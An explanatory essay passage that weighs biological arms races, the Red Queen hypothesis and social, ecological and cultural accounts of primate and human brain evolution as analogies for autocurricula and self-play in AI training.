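# Biological arms races and the social intelligence hypothesis as analogies for autocurricula

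## What arms races, social intelligence and autocurricula are

Humans have very large brains for their size, and biologists disagree about why. Some point to competition. An animal that lives among clever rivals does better if it is cleverer still, its descendants then face cleverer rivals, and the process repeats. Some AI researchers have inferred from this account that programs that learn by competing with each other might keep getting more capable without anyone designing harder tasks for them.

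Whether competition produced human minds and whether it would produce artificial ones are separate questions. Competition could have shaped the human brain under conditions that no training run reproduces. It could also be a good way to train programs even if human brains grew because they helped people find food.

### Why a large brain needs explaining

A heritable trait spreads by natural selection when individuals that have it leave more surviving offspring than those that do not. Energy that an animal uses for one organ is unavailable for growth, fighting disease or raising young, so selection tends to shrink an organ that uses a lot of energy unless its benefits to survival and reproduction outweigh that loss.

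The human brain makes up about 2% of an adult's body mass but uses about 20% of daily energy intake, according to *From fossils to mind* (2023). *The significance of the subplate for evolution and developmental plasticity* (2013) reports that most mammals use only 3–4% of their resting energy on the brain, and monkeys and apes about 8%. The same paper reports that the human brain's share of resting energy is highest early in life, at roughly 87% in a newborn and 44% in a five-year-old, whose brain uses three times as much energy as a chimpanzee's.

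The human brain also grew quickly by evolutionary standards. *Why did the human brain size evolve?* (González-Forero and Gómez-Robles, 2025) reports that brain size has tripled over the last 4 million years, starting from the australopiths, early relatives of humans whose brains were slightly larger than a chimpanzee's. This expansion did not happen in every branch of the family. *Homo naledi* and *Homo floresiensis*, two fairly late species, had less than half the brain mass of modern humans.

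Some benefit must have outweighed the disadvantages of a larger brain in the lineage that led to modern humans, but it need not have been intelligence itself. Selection can enlarge an organ as a by-product of favoring another trait, and González-Forero and Gómez-Robles take seriously the possibility that this happened with the brain.

### Arms races and the Red Queen

In biology, an arms race is a sequence in which each party's improvement selects for a counter-improvement in the other. Faster antelopes leave slow cheetahs hungry, which selects for faster cheetahs, which in turn select for faster antelopes. A thicker coat, by contrast, keeps protecting an animal from the cold because the cold does not get worse in response. Richard Dawkins and John Krebs wrote the classic analysis of arms races in 1979.

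A related idea, the Red Queen, comes from the evolutionary biologist Leigh Van Valen. He took the name from Lewis Carroll's *Through the Looking-Glass*, in which the Red Queen tells Alice that she must run as fast as she can just to stay where she is. In Van Valen's account, species must likewise keep evolving just to hold their place against other evolving species. If a species' environment consists largely of other species, their evolution keeps changing what it must adapt to. Biologists had tended to picture evolution as climbing a fixed hill, with change slowing to a halt near the top, according to *Running with the Red Queen*, a 2014 review by Michael Brockhurst and colleagues.

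Van Valen proposed this in 1973 to explain an odd pattern in the fossil record. He had gathered the durations of about 25,000 taxonomic groups (species, genera, families and so on), according to the Digital Atlas of Ancient Life's *5.3 Abiotic vs. biotic causes of macroevolution*. The method works like a life table for people. Take all the genera in some larger group, line them up so that each one starts at age zero, and plot the fraction still alive at each later age, using a logarithmic vertical axis. If older genera are safer than young ones, the curve flattens out. If genera wear out with age, it steepens. If age makes no difference, the result is a straight line, and the fraction surviving to age *x* is

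*l*(*x*) = *e*^(−*ax*)

where *a* is a constant rate of extinction. The time it takes for half the genera to disappear is then 0.693/*a*, as Van Valen, in *Taxonomic Survivorship Curves* (1979), later set out. For example, a group that loses 10% of its genera every million years will halve about every 6.6 million years, and a genus that has already lasted 20 million years has no better prospects than one that has just appeared.

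Van Valen wanted to show that the risk of extinction rises with age, according to *Reconciling taxon senescence with the Red Queen's Hypothesis*, a 2017 paper by Indrė Žliobaitė and colleagues. Instead he found that the lines were roughly straight. This is surprising, since one might expect a long-surviving lineage to be well adapted and therefore less likely to die out. The rate also differed a good deal between groups, so extinction was not simply a matter of chance. Early trilobites, for instance, died out about twice as fast as late ones, according to Occam's Typewriter's *The Original Red Queen's Hypothesis* (2010).

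Van Valen's explanation was that species with a similar way of life compete for a fixed total of resources, so one species' gain is a loss for the others. In his account, no lineage builds up a lasting lead, because its competitors, predators and parasites are evolving too, and new adversaries replace the ones that lose.

Tests of Van Valen's law have had mixed results. Žliobaitė (2024), in *Laws of macroevolutionary expansion*, tested it on individual species of fossil mammals and found convincingly straight lines for the six largest orders. In the tribe that includes humans and their extinct relatives, older species seemed more likely to die out, but the data are few and may partly reflect researchers' habit of splitting these fossils into too many species. Kocáková, Silvestro and colleagues, in *Global extinction events and persistent age-dependency in sharks and rays* (2025), found that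 young species of sharks and rays were consistently more vulnerable to extinction over the past 145 million years, especially those less than 4 million years old. Their survey of earlier work lists some groups in which younger species were more likely to die out and others in which older species were.

The newest challenge comes from marine fossils. In *Survivorship Bias Explains Age-Dependent Extinction in Fossil Genera*, Tikhonov, Sneppen and colleagues (2026) confirm that older genera were more likely to survive extinction events, but attribute this to sorting. In their model, each genus has a fixed toughness, assigned at random. Each extinction event removes as many genera as were lost in the fossil record, mostly the weaker ones, though chance also plays a part. The old genera that remain are therefore tougher on average, although none of them has become any tougher. The model accounts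 for 64% of the variation in survival, and letting toughness grow with age barely improves the fit. Van Valen's law therefore fails as a statistical statement about these genera, but there is still no sign that a long history of competition makes a lineage safer.

The Red Queen hypothesis can hold even if the law of constant extinction is false. Johnson (2025), in *Curve-fitting alone cannot validate neutral theory*, points out that the hypothesis is compatible with higher extinction among young species, which often have small ranges.

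Neither version of the idea implies that abilities rise over time. Two species may both improve, so that later forms would beat earlier ones, which biologists call arms-race dynamics. Alternatively, a rare type may spread because its opponents have not adapted to it, then lose its advantage once it is common. Under these fluctuating-selection dynamics, types come and go without lasting improvement. Species keep evolving in both cases, but only arms-race dynamics could build up something like a mind.

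### Rivals within the group

The opponents in an arms race can also be members of the same species (conspecifics). Much of what matters to a monkey in a troop, such as food, mates and safety, depends on what the other monkeys do, and they are about as clever as it is.

The social intelligence hypothesis is the broad claim that the demands of social life selected for greater cognitive ability. One version, the Machiavellian intelligence hypothesis, stresses outwitting, manipulating and allying with rivals in the group, and owes much to the psychologist Nicholas Humphrey. Another version, the social brain hypothesis, was developed by the anthropologist Robin Dunbar. It links the size and complexity of social groups to the size of the brain or of the neocortex, the brain's outer layer, which is folded in humans.

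There are competing explanations for why brains grew. According to ecological hypotheses, they grew to solve problems such as finding and processing food, and according to the cultural brain hypothesis, they grew to acquire, store and manage knowledge, much of it learned from others. Several of these pressures may have acted together, which makes it hard to isolate the effect of any one.

### Autocurricula and self-play

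The AI side of the comparison starts with reinforcement learning, which trains a program by trial and error. The program, called an agent, takes actions and receives a numerical reward for how well it did. Training adjusts the agent's policy, its rule for choosing actions, so that actions that led to high rewards become more likely.

An agent's environment limits how much it can learn. *Autocurricula and the Emergence of Innovation from Social Interaction* (Leibo, Hughes and colleagues, 2019) illustrates this with the board game Go. In a one-player version, the player places black stones on a 19 × 19 grid and tries to surround as much territory as possible. The best solution is to place stones all along the edge, and once the player has discovered this there is nothing left to learn. In the two-player version, an opponent places a white stone after each black one. White's stones block black's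 expansion, and each player can counter the other's plans, which makes a game that has occupied millions of people for millennia. The board is the same in both versions, so all of the added difficulty comes from the opponent.

In machine learning, a curriculum is a sequence of tasks, normally chosen by a researcher, that guides learning. An autocurriculum is a sequence of learning challenges that interacting agents create for each other as they adapt. In chess, for example, when white finds a good reply to black's favorite opening, the opening becomes less effective and black has a new problem to solve, even though the rules haven't changed. Leibo and colleagues apply the term to evolving species as well as to learning programs, and the biological analogy depends on this broader use.

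Self-play is the simplest way to produce an autocurriculum. The agent trains against current or past copies of itself, so it always has an opponent of suitable strength, and that opponent can learn to exploit any weakness in its play. TD-Gammon, an early example, was the first program to play backgammon competitively with human experts. AlphaZero later learned chess, Go and the Japanese game shogi through self-play.

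The challenges may not get harder. Rock-paper-scissors is intransitive, since paper beats rock and scissors beat paper, but rock beats scissors. Two agents adapting to each other in such a game can cycle through the same strategies forever, much like host and parasite types that take turns being common. Forgetting can also cause cycles in more complex games, because an agent that forgets how to counter an old strategy becomes vulnerable to it again. Developers therefore usually have the agent play against a varied pool of its past versions as well as the latest one.

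### Stand-ins for intelligence

Testing any of the biological claims requires comparing the intelligence of different species. No one can measure intelligence directly, least of all in extinct animals, so researchers use indirect measures.

The most common measure is relative brain size, which compares an animal's brain with the size expected for its body. Researchers fit a curve to brain and body mass across many species and measure how far each species lies above or below it. They don't use the simple ratio of brain to body mass because small animals have proportionally large brains, and the ratio is about 1/40 for both mice and humans. One widely used curve for mammals gives an expected brain mass of 0.12 × (body mass)^(2/3), with both masses in grams. For a 65 kg person, the expected mass is about 194 grams, so an actual brain of 1,350 grams is about seven times the expected size. González-Forero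 and Gómez-Robles give a figure of just over five. These figures depend on the reference species and the exponent, and they can also change for reasons unrelated to the brain. For example, a lineage that evolves a smaller body while its brain stays the same size will score higher.

The neocortex ratio divides the volume of the neocortex by the volume of the rest of the brain. It is meant to focus on the part most involved in flexible behavior, but fossil skulls do not preserve the neocortex, and birds do not have one. This focus also leaves out the cerebellum, a structure at the back of the brain. *From fossils to mind* notes that the cerebellum contains roughly 80% of the brain's neurons in humans.

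Counting neurons avoids some of these problems. In *Scaling of Brain Metabolism with a Fixed Energy Budget per Neuron* (2011), the neuroscientist Suzana Herculano-Houzel reports that a human brain has about ten times as many neurons as expected in a rodent brain of the same size. Volume alone can therefore be badly misleading when comparing species that are not closely related. But counting neurons requires brain tissue, so it cannot be done on fossils, and it does not show how the neurons are connected.

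Test scores come closest to measuring what researchers care about, but they are also the hardest to compare. An animal may fail a puzzle because it is frightened, isn't hungry, or has no hands, and a task that suits a monkey may make little sense to a crow.

### Why species are not independent data points

Suppose a researcher finds that, among twenty primate species, those with larger brains live in larger groups. If ten of the species inherited both traits from one large-brained, sociable ancestor, and the other ten inherited theirs from a small-brained, solitary one, the data are closer to a single comparison between two ancestors than to twenty independent pieces of evidence. Those two ancestors might have differed in both traits by chance.

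Ordinary statistical tests assume that data points are independent. *Phylogenetic Comparative Methods can Provide Important Insights* (2018) explains that data from related species violate this assumption, because close relatives tend to be similar whatever trait is measured.

The biologist Joseph Felsenstein published the best-known remedy, independent contrasts, in 1985. It compares the differences that arose after lineages split, rather than the species themselves. For two sister species, the researcher subtracts one brain size from the other and does the same for group size. The researcher then divides each difference by the square root of the total length of the two branches, because lineages that have been apart longer have had more time to diverge. After estimating the values for the pair's common ancestor, the researcher repeats the procedure further down the family tree, so that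 twenty species yield nineteen contrasts. If the brain contrasts correlate with the group-size contrasts, the two traits have tended to change together, and the pattern is not just the result of one old split.

According to *Shedding light on the ‘dark side’ of phylogenetic comparative methods* (2016), this correction assumes that the tree has the right shape and branch lengths, and that the traits evolve roughly as a random walk. Researchers who use different trees or different sets of species can therefore reach different answers from similar data.

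Even a sound correlation between group size and brain size doesn't show which causes which. Living in large groups may select for larger brains, but as González-Forero and Gómez-Robles point out, brains that grew for some other reason may also allow animals to live in larger groups. They add that the great expansion of the human brain happened in a single lineage, and its cause may differ from whatever enlarged the brains of other primates.

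## The case that social rivals drove intelligence

The modern social explanation of intelligence began with lemurs, the primates of Madagascar. Their branch split off from the main primate lineage about 60 million years ago, according to *The lemur baseline* (2020), and several species live in troops much like those of monkeys. Alison Jolly, a primatologist who watched lemurs in the wild in the 1960s, noticed that they were socially skilled but far worse than monkeys at handling objects. In *Lemur Social Behavior and Primate Intelligence* (1966), she argued that primates did not need a monkey's cleverness to form societies, since lemurs maintain theirs without it. She concluded that social life probably came first and that intelligence developed within it.

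Her premise looks weaker now. Older studies found lemurs and their relatives worse than monkeys and apes at physical problems, but *The lemur baseline* cites recent studies that found similar skills in both groups. The social explanation also has trouble accounting for lemurs' brains, which are smaller for their body size than monkeys' and are no larger in species that live in larger groups. Group living may therefore be necessary but not sufficient for a monkey's intelligence.

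Nicholas Humphrey came to a similar view by asking what apes need their intelligence for. Apes in laboratories solve problems that require reasoning, but he had not heard of a wild ape using its full intelligence to solve a practical problem. In *The social function of intellect*, Humphrey (1976) recalled watching gorillas in the Virunga mountains for two months. They had plenty of food and few predators, and did little except eat, sleep and play. Since selection reduces abilities that animals don't use, he concluded that apes must be using their intelligence for something other than subsistence.

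Chimpanzees fish for termites by pushing a probe into a mound and pulling out the insects. Humphrey argued that this is not the counterexample it might seem, because it takes knowledge more than reasoning. The researcher Geza Teleki had tried it himself and found no way to work out beforehand which probe to use, where to put it or how to twiddle it. He learned by trial and error and by copying Leakey, an experienced chimpanzee. An animal that can copy its elders has less need to be inventive, so Humphrey suggested that such techniques may even become a substitute for intelligence.

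Other animals pose a different kind of problem. In Humphrey's reading of *Robinson Crusoe*, life on the island became really difficult only when Man Friday arrived. He compared social life to chess, in which each move allows several replies, so a player has to look ahead along many branches. Memorized techniques are not enough, because the other player is also thinking. The evidence an animal acts on is "ephemeral, ambiguous and liable to change", partly because of its own actions.

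### How rivalry feeds on itself

Humphrey then argued that the problem gets harder as animals get better at solving it. If the monkeys in a troop differ in how well they predict each other, and the difference is partly heritable, the good predictors get more food, mates and allies, and leave more offspring. The average monkey in the next generation is then a better predictor, and is also harder to predict because it takes more account of what the others are about to do. A monkey that would once have been among the cleverest is now ordinary, and only those above the new average have an advantage.

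For example, a monkey that waits for its rival to leave before picking up food does better than one that grabs the food in full view. The rival can counter this by only pretending to leave, and the monkey can respond by checking whether the rival has really gone. Baimel, Juda and colleagues (2021), in *Machiavellian strategist or cultural learner*, describe this as selection for competitors who can reason one step further than their rivals, although they favor a cultural explanation of human intelligence.

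A fixed environment does not produce this kind of escalation. Once an animal can extract most of the termites from a mound, being cleverer gains it very little. Humphrey compared this to a school exam, on which even Einstein could not score more than 100%. Competition with rivals has no maximum score, because an animal gains by being better than they are. If every monkey in a troop became twice as clever, their ranks would stay the same, but a monkey slightly cleverer than the rest would gain as much as before.

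Humphrey called this an evolutionary "ratchet" and likened it to a self-winding watch, but he did not expect it to run forever. Animals cannot feed while they socialize, so he calculated that if they socialize all morning, they must be at least twice as productive in the afternoon. He thought the process would most likely stop when disputes took more time to settle than the animals could spare. A large brain's demand for energy sets another limit. Animals never run out of problems to solve, but limits on time and energy can still halt the process, and later mathematical models address where this would happen.

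One of the loop's two assumptions is that individuals with better social skills have more surviving offspring than others in the same population. *Linking social attention to reproductive state and future reproduction in female monkeys* (2026) describes this as a key prediction of the social intelligence hypothesis, and notes that many studies have instead compared brain sizes across species.

The other assumption is that a complicated society already exists. Humphrey thought such societies formed because they helped animals pass on learned skills. Young primates have more time to learn if adults look after them for longer, and can learn more if old, experienced animals stay in the group. The resulting mixture of infants, cousins and grandparents creates many conflicts, and in Humphrey's account this rivalry then becomes the driver of intelligence.

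### Records of deception

Humphrey admitted that researchers had no agreed measures of social complexity or intelligence. He wanted a laboratory test in which the problem kept changing, partly in response to what the animal did, and suggested that a computer-controlled machine could act as the social partner. The psychologists Andrew Whiten and Richard Byrne instead went to the field to look for signs of social skill.

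They studied tactical deception, in which an animal uses a normally honest act in a setting where another animal familiar with the act is likely to misread it. They had seen a young baboon do this. An adult female was feeding on a patch of loosened turf when the youngster approached and screamed, although she had not threatened it. The group's adult male ran over as if she had attacked. She retreated, and the youngster ate. The same thing happened twice more within minutes.

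Acts of tactical deception are rare, and a researcher who sees only one or two may be embarrassed to publish them. For *Tactical deception in primates*, Whiten and Byrne (1988) sent a questionnaire to 115 primatologists and pooled the 75 records they received with a few published ones. They sorted the records into thirteen kinds of deception, including hiding, distraction and getting a third animal to intervene.

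One recorded incident among chimpanzees closely resembles the contest over food described above. A chimpanzee was alone at a feeding site when a box of bananas opened. Another chimpanzee appeared, so the first one shut the box, walked off and sat looking around as if nothing had happened. The newcomer left, hid behind a tree and watched. When the first chimpanzee reopened the box, the newcomer came back and took the bananas.

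The collection could not show which species deceive most. Baboons, macaques and their close relatives were the only group with examples of all thirteen kinds of deception, but about half of the researchers contacted studied that group, and only seven studied lemurs and their relatives. In *Cognitive Evolution in Primates* (1992), Byrne and Whiten later adjusted for how much attention each group had received. Baboons and especially chimpanzees still stood out, and the records included no deception by lemurs or their relatives.

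In *Neocortex size predicts deception rate in primates*, Byrne and Corp (2004) then compared these rates with brain measurements. They used 18 species from all the major branches of the primates, according to National Geographic's *Machiavellian Monkeys*. After allowing for how much observers had watched each species, they found that species with a larger neocortex deceived more. The size of the rest of the brain had no significant effect.

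Group size had no significant effect either, which is surprising if a larger group means more rivals to outwit. As with other correlations of this kind, the neocortex may have grown for some other reason.

### Whether deceivers need to read minds

The behavior in these records may look cleverer than it is. The young baboon may once have screamed in real fear, seen the adult male chase the female away, and ended up with her food. After that, it could have repeated what had worked without any idea of what the male believed.

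Whiten and Byrne raised doubts of this kind themselves. In one record, a female olive baboon groomed a male that was holding a dead antelope until he lolled back, then snatched the carcass and ran. She may have planned this, or she may have wanted the meat, turned to grooming because she couldn't get it, and taken her chance when he relaxed. Whiten and Byrne accepted that anecdotes can only be a starting point for more systematic work, and that asking for examples of deception brings in mostly positive cases.

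Some recorded cases are harder to explain by simple learning. A female hamadryas baboon spent 20 minutes edging about two meters to a spot behind a rock, where she groomed a young male. The leader of her group often did not tolerate such grooming. From where he sat, the leader could see her back and the top of her head, but not her hands or the young male. A rule such as "move until I can't see him" would not have led her to that position, because the position depended on what the leader could see. This is a single observation, though, and the researcher who made it considered whether the position was accidental. He doubted that it was, mainly because she had moved so slowly.

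By 2004, Byrne and Corp were describing deception as a product of "rapid learning and extensive social knowledge". Humphrey's loop can work through such learning, because an animal that quickly learns which tricks work on which companions will beat slower learners, and companions that quickly learn to ignore false alarms will be harder to fool. However, rapid learning also helps animals find food, so deception alone cannot show that rapid learning evolved because of rivals.

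### Dunbar's number

Robin Dunbar used group size as a measure of social demands. A group of 10 animals has 45 possible pairs, and a group of 50 has 1,225. If a monkey has to know who is allied with whom, the number of relationships it must track grows much faster than the size of its group.

In *Neocortex Size as a Constraint on Group Size in Primates* (1992), Dunbar compared average group size with the neocortex ratio in 38 genera of primates other than humans. The line that he fitted was

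log₁₀ *N* = 0.093 + 3.389 log₁₀ *C*

where *N* is group size and *C* is the neocortex ratio. According to this equation, doubling the ratio goes with a group about ten times as large. The human ratio is about 4.1, which gives a group of 148, and Dunbar rounded this to 150. He interpreted it as the number of stable relationships that a person's brain can manage.

The 95% confidence interval ran from 100 to 230, and even that assumes the line continues to a ratio higher than any other living primate's. Dunbar looked for support in descriptions of hunter-gatherers, who lived in bands of 30–50, larger groupings of 100–200 and tribes of 500–2,500. The middle range matches the prediction, but the match is not very strong evidence because there were three ranges to choose from. Patrik Lindenfors and colleagues repeated the analysis in 2021 with newer data and several statistical methods. Their estimates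 ranged from 16 to 109, with confidence intervals that together stretched from 2 to 520, so they concluded that this method cannot establish a limit for humans.

The correlation among monkeys and apes could hold up even if the human figure does not. Later comparative studies disagree about that too.

### From outwitting rivals to keeping groups together

Dunbar's explanation of the correlation later moved away from deceit. Dunbar and Shultz (2007), in *Evolution in the Social Brain*, write that many readers had taken "Machiavellian" to mean trickery, which they were reluctant to attribute to animals, and that "social brain" was a less contentious label. They also describe a different problem for the brain, that of holding a group together. Primates live in groups mainly to be safer from predators, but animals that feed in the same place get in each other's way and quarrel. The group will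 break up unless its members can defuse these conflicts and coordinate. Monkeys and apes do this largely through close bonds, which they often maintain by grooming. Dunbar estimated that people in a group of 150 would have to spend as much as 42% of their time grooming, and speculated that language evolved as a substitute that takes less time.

Dunbar and Shultz based this account partly on comparisons with other animals. In birds, carnivores, bats and hoofed mammals, species that form pair bonds had larger brains for their size than species with other mating systems. Brain size rose with group size only in monkeys and apes. Dunbar and Shultz suggested that monkeys and apes had come to bond with their companions in the way that other animals bond only with a mate.

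This change matters because cooperation need not produce an arms race. Dunbar and Shultz offered two possible reasons why a pair bond is mentally demanding. One is that parents have to coordinate, for instance by taking turns to feed and keep watch. If one parent gets better at this, the other's task becomes easier. The other reason is that an animal has to choose a mate that will be loyal and do its share. Better cheats then select for better judges of character, which is an arms race. Dunbar and Shultz left open which reason was more important.

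Group size raises a similar difficulty. If predators make groups of 50 the safest, a brain that can manage 50 companions is good enough, and the pressure for a larger one ends. Dunbar's correlation may show that social life is demanding, but it does not show that the demands keep rising. Humphrey described a struggle among schemers, but he also proposed that the chief role of creative intellect is "to hold society together", and that sympathy usually tempers the selfishness of social animals.

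### Why only humans

Baboons and chimpanzees also live among rivals, so a theory of self-reinforcing rivalry has to explain why they did not develop human-like minds. The evolutionary biologist Richard Alexander's explanation, set out at length in *The Biology of Moral Systems* (1987), was conflict between groups. He argued that human groups grew large because the main danger was other human groups. When one group became larger or better organized, its neighbors had to keep up or risk defeat. Protection from predators might explain why early humans lived in bands, but a few dozen armed people can drive off a lion, and human groups grew far larger than that.

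Mark Flinn, David Geary and Carol Ward developed this argument in *Ecological Dominance, Social Competition, and Coalitionary Arms Races* (2005). In most species, predators, hunger, disease and climate strongly influence which individuals leave offspring. A monkey that is slightly better at politics gains little if a leopard is likely to eat it, and a larger brain makes it more vulnerable to famine. Human ancestors gradually gained more control over such dangers, for example through better tools and cooperative hunting. Flinn, Geary and Ward call this ecological dominance. Food and disease still mattered, but which people left more offspring depended more and more on how they dealt with other people.

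Chimpanzees compete in coalitions, and Flinn, Geary and Ward assume that early human ancestors did too. A coalition member has to anticipate enemies while keeping allies who might desert. Whenever one coalition became better at planning or staying united, it became more dangerous to the others, which put them under pressure to improve. Dunbar's bonding skills, which help a group stay united, can therefore be part of an arms race after all.

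On this view, a runaway process needs both rival coalitions and dominance over the environment, and chimpanzees have only the coalitions. Baimel and colleagues likewise mention competition between groups as a possible reason the process ran away only in humans, for whom other humans had become something like dangerous predators.

The argument leaves the first stage of human brain growth unexplained. Human ancestors presumably needed considerable skill to become dominant, and that skill may have come from the demands of getting food or from learning from each other. Rivalry between coalitions would then explain only the later growth. One test would be whether brains grew fastest after predators and hunger had become less important causes of death. But fossils show skull size much better than they show why some individuals left more descendants than others, and Flinn, Geary and Ward conceded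 that the available data made strong tests of their model difficult.

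## The case that food and learned skills drove intelligence

Two views of how intelligence evolved could explain the skills that let human ancestors dominate their environment. In the ecological view, the demands of finding food drove intelligence, and in the cultural view, the benefits of learning from others did. Primates have rivals in both views, but neither view requires an arms race between those rivals.

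### Finding and extracting food

Fruit is harder to find in a forest than leaves because it grows on scattered trees, ripens at different times and soon rots. A fruit-eater therefore does better if it remembers where the trees are and when to return. Spider monkeys, which eat fruit, have larger brains for their size than leaf-eating howler monkeys, according to *An intraspecific appraisal of the social intelligence hypothesis* (2018), and wider analyses of primate diets have found a similar link. Fruit also provides more energy than leaves, so the same diet may both favor a larger brain and help supply the energy it needs.

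Rosati's *Foraging Cognition* (2017) reviews tests of what animals can do, because brain size is only a crude stand-in for ability. Chimpanzees and bonobos are close relatives with similar societies, but chimpanzees depend more on scattered fruit, and bonobos more on herbs that grow evenly across the ground. In one test, apes watched a person hide food at ten places in a large outdoor area and searched for it after a delay. Chimpanzees remembered the hiding places better than bonobos did. They were also more willing to wait a minute or two for three pieces of food instead of taking one piece immediately. Both results fit the way chimpanzees feed, since they make longer trips between food patches and spend more time extracting food with tools than bonobos do.

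A larger comparison tested self-control in 23 species of lemurs, monkeys and apes. In one task, the animals learned to reach into the side of an opaque cylinder to get food. The experimenters then switched to a transparent cylinder, so the animals had to resist grabbing straight at the visible food. Species with more varied diets did better, even after a correction for shared ancestry, but group size did not predict success. This is some evidence against the idea that social life improved intelligence in general.

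Social skills follow a different pattern. Ring-tailed lemurs, which live in large groups with complex hierarchies, are average among lemurs at remembering where food is but unusually good at following another's gaze and judging what others can see. Ruffed lemurs, whose diet is more than 90% fruit, have the best spatial memory but do poorly on the social tests. Rosati concludes that diet and social life shaped different abilities. If so, there may be no single answer to what drove intelligence.

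Humans also have an unusual diet. Hunter-gatherers eat meat, nuts, honey and starchy roots, which provide a lot of energy but take time and skill to obtain or prepare. Hunter-gatherers travel farther each day than other apes, and they carry food back to a camp and share it, so a hunter who comes home with nothing can still eat. Rosati predicts that humans should therefore have especially good spatial memory, patience and self-control, but few studies have compared humans with other primates on realistic foraging problems.

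The ecological view still needs an explanation for why brains kept growing. Humphrey objected that being cleverer no longer helps an animal once it has mastered a fixed environment. One possible answer is that environments change.

### Surviving bad seasons

According to the cognitive buffer hypothesis, a large brain helps an animal adjust its behavior when conditions change. A bird whose usual food disappears under snow, for example, may survive by learning to eat something else. A large brain takes longer to develop, which delays reproduction, but the animal can make up for the delay by living longer. *Longevity is associated with relative brain size in birds* (2017) supports this part of the hypothesis. *Ecological not social factors explain brain size in cephalopods* (Basava, Bendixen and colleagues, 2026) cites similar results for mammals and amphibians, but also a recent analysis of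 whales and dolphins in which larger brains were associated with shorter lives.

The link between brain size and changeable environments is weaker. *Environmental variation and the evolution of large brains in birds* (2016) reports that birds in more variable environments have larger brains for their size, but that this variation explains only about 4% of the differences in brain size. The figure is 44% among owls, so the effect may depend heavily on a bird's way of life. *Alternative ecological strategies lead to avian brain size bimodality in variable habitats* (2019) notes that grouse have small brains yet live in harsh, variable places all year. *Seasonality and brain size are negatively associated in frogs* (2017) finds the reverse relationship in frogs and attributes it to the energy a large brain needs, which is harder to supply through a long lean season.

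Even where the correlation exists, it may not have the cause the hypothesis proposes. Washington University in St. Louis' *Which came first* (2017) describes a study by Trevor Fristoe, Andrew Iwaniuk and Carlos Botero that tested the hypothesis. Using decades of North American bird counts, they found that large-brained species kept steadier populations where temperature and rainfall varied a lot, so large brains helped birds cope with changeable conditions. They then used a family tree of the world's birds to estimate whether large brains or variable habitats came first. Large brains had evolved equally often in stable and variable habitats, but lineages that already had them were more likely to move into variable ones.

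Critics of the social account suspect a similar reversal of cause and effect. If animals with larger brains know more ways to get food, the same stretch of forest can support more of them, so they can live in larger groups.

### Brains as stores of know-how

Muthukrishna, Doebeli and colleagues (2018), in *The Cultural Brain Hypothesis*, turned this idea into a mathematical model. It rests on three assumptions:

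- Larger brains are costly. They need more energy, take longer to develop and make birth harder.
- Larger brains can hold more adaptive knowledge, which is any knowledge that helps an animal survive or reproduce. It could be how to crack a nut or how to deceive a rival.
- Animals with more adaptive knowledge are more likely to survive or have more offspring.

Each simulated animal has a brain size *b*, an amount of adaptive knowledge *a*, and a probability *s* of learning from others instead of by itself. Its knowledge cannot exceed its brain size. The animal's chance of dying before it reproduces is

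*d* = (*b*²/10,000) × *e*^(−*λa*/*b*)

where *λ* is high in places where a little know-how greatly improves survival, for instance by unlocking a lot of food. An animal with a brain size of 50 and no knowledge has a 25% chance of dying. If *λ* is 1, filling that brain with knowledge reduces the risk to about 9%. A large brain with nothing in it is just a burden.

The simulation starts with 50 groups of ten animals that all learn only by themselves. In each generation, the young learn alone or from a parent, and may then learn more, alone or from other adults. Some move to another group. The survivors reproduce, and their offspring inherit their brain size and their tendency to copy, with occasional mutations. Animals that know more than their groupmates tend to have more offspring, and groups that know more can grow larger. Muthukrishna and colleagues ran the simulation for 200,000 generations,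 which for humans would be 5–6 million years.

Most runs ended in an asocial regime, in which animals mainly learned on their own. Brains could still grow large if the environment rewarded knowledge enough. Basava and colleagues call this the asocial brain hypothesis, and they report that it fits the brains of octopuses, squid and cuttlefish, most of which are largely solitary.

Other runs ended in a social regime, in which animals learned mostly from each other. In these runs, brain size and group size were closely correlated (*r* = 0.72), because larger groups had more knowledge to copy. The correlation was weaker in the asocial regime (*r* = 0.42). Estimates for real primates, using relative neocortex size, range from 0.48 to 0.61. The model could therefore explain why the correlation appears in primates but not in carnivores or hoofed mammals, which learn less from each other.

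A few of the social runs reached cumulative culture, in which a group knows things that none of its members could have discovered alone. Muthukrishna and colleagues counted a run as cumulative if an animal with an average brain had less than a 0.1% chance of working out by itself what the average group member knew. Once a run reaches this point, growing knowledge selects for brains that can hold more of it, and those brains allow knowledge to grow further.

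Humphrey also describes a self-reinforcing loop, but one in which clever companions are a threat. In the learned-skills account they are mainly a resource, because an animal gains from living among others that know more than it does. If this process made humans intelligent, AI agents might need knowledgeable predecessors to learn from more than they need strong opponents.

Muthukrishna and colleagues varied the strength of competition in their model, meaning how much an animal's number of offspring depended on knowing more than its groupmates. The takeoff was most likely when competition was weak, and less likely when it was absent or strong. Under strong competition, large-brained animals that learned alone quickly took over. The population then had too little variation in the tendency to copy for social learning to spread, and the population often died out.

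The model shows that cultural learning could have produced the patterns seen in primates, but not that it did. Part of the result also follows from the assumption that knowledge lets a habitat support larger groups. If predation risk mostly determines group size, as Dunbar and Shultz suggest, that part of the result is weaker evidence.

### Why copying must be accurate

If each learner picks up, on average, 75% of what its teacher knows, an adult with 40 units of knowledge will have a child with 30 and a grandchild with about 22, and the tradition will fade unless someone adds to it. In the model, some learners come to know more than their teachers by luck. A learner has to do a third better than expected to match its teacher at 75% fidelity, but only about 5% better at 95% fidelity, so improvements are much more likely to outpace losses when fidelity is high.

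Group size matters because learners can choose whom to copy. If one learner in twenty surpasses its teacher, a group of ten has about a 40% chance of producing at least one such learner, while a group of 100 is almost certain to. The next generation can then copy whoever knows the most. This also requires contact between people, because learners can't copy an expert they never meet.

The copying fidelity needed for the takeoff depended on how the simulated animals learned at the start. When they all started out as copiers, social learning and large brains evolved under a wide range of conditions once fidelity exceeded 85%. When they all started out learning alone, which is more realistic, fidelity had to be close to 100%, because the first copiers do badly when their companions know little worth copying. The true threshold may be lower, since Muthukrishna and colleagues deliberately put copiers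 at a disadvantage. Young animals that relied on copying could miss the second chance to learn that lone learners always got.

The barrier may explain why many animals learn from each other but only humans have built up so much culture. To cross it, a species needs ancestors that were already good at discovering things for themselves and an environment where knowledge is useful. People have since found ways to copy each other even more accurately, such as schooling and writing, and language models learn from the text people have left behind.

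### Toddlers and apes compared

If humans evolved above all to learn from others, young children should be far better than apes at social tasks before they are much better at anything else. If humans simply have more general intelligence, young children should be ahead on both social and physical tasks. Herrmann, Call and colleagues tested these predictions in *Humans Have Evolved Specialized Skills of Social Cognition* (2007) with 105 German children aged two and a half, 106 chimpanzees and 32 orangutans. The physical tasks included tracking hidden rewards, comparing quantities and choosing a suitable tool. The social tasks involved copying a solution, understanding a hint about where a reward was, following a person's gaze and working out what someone was trying to do.

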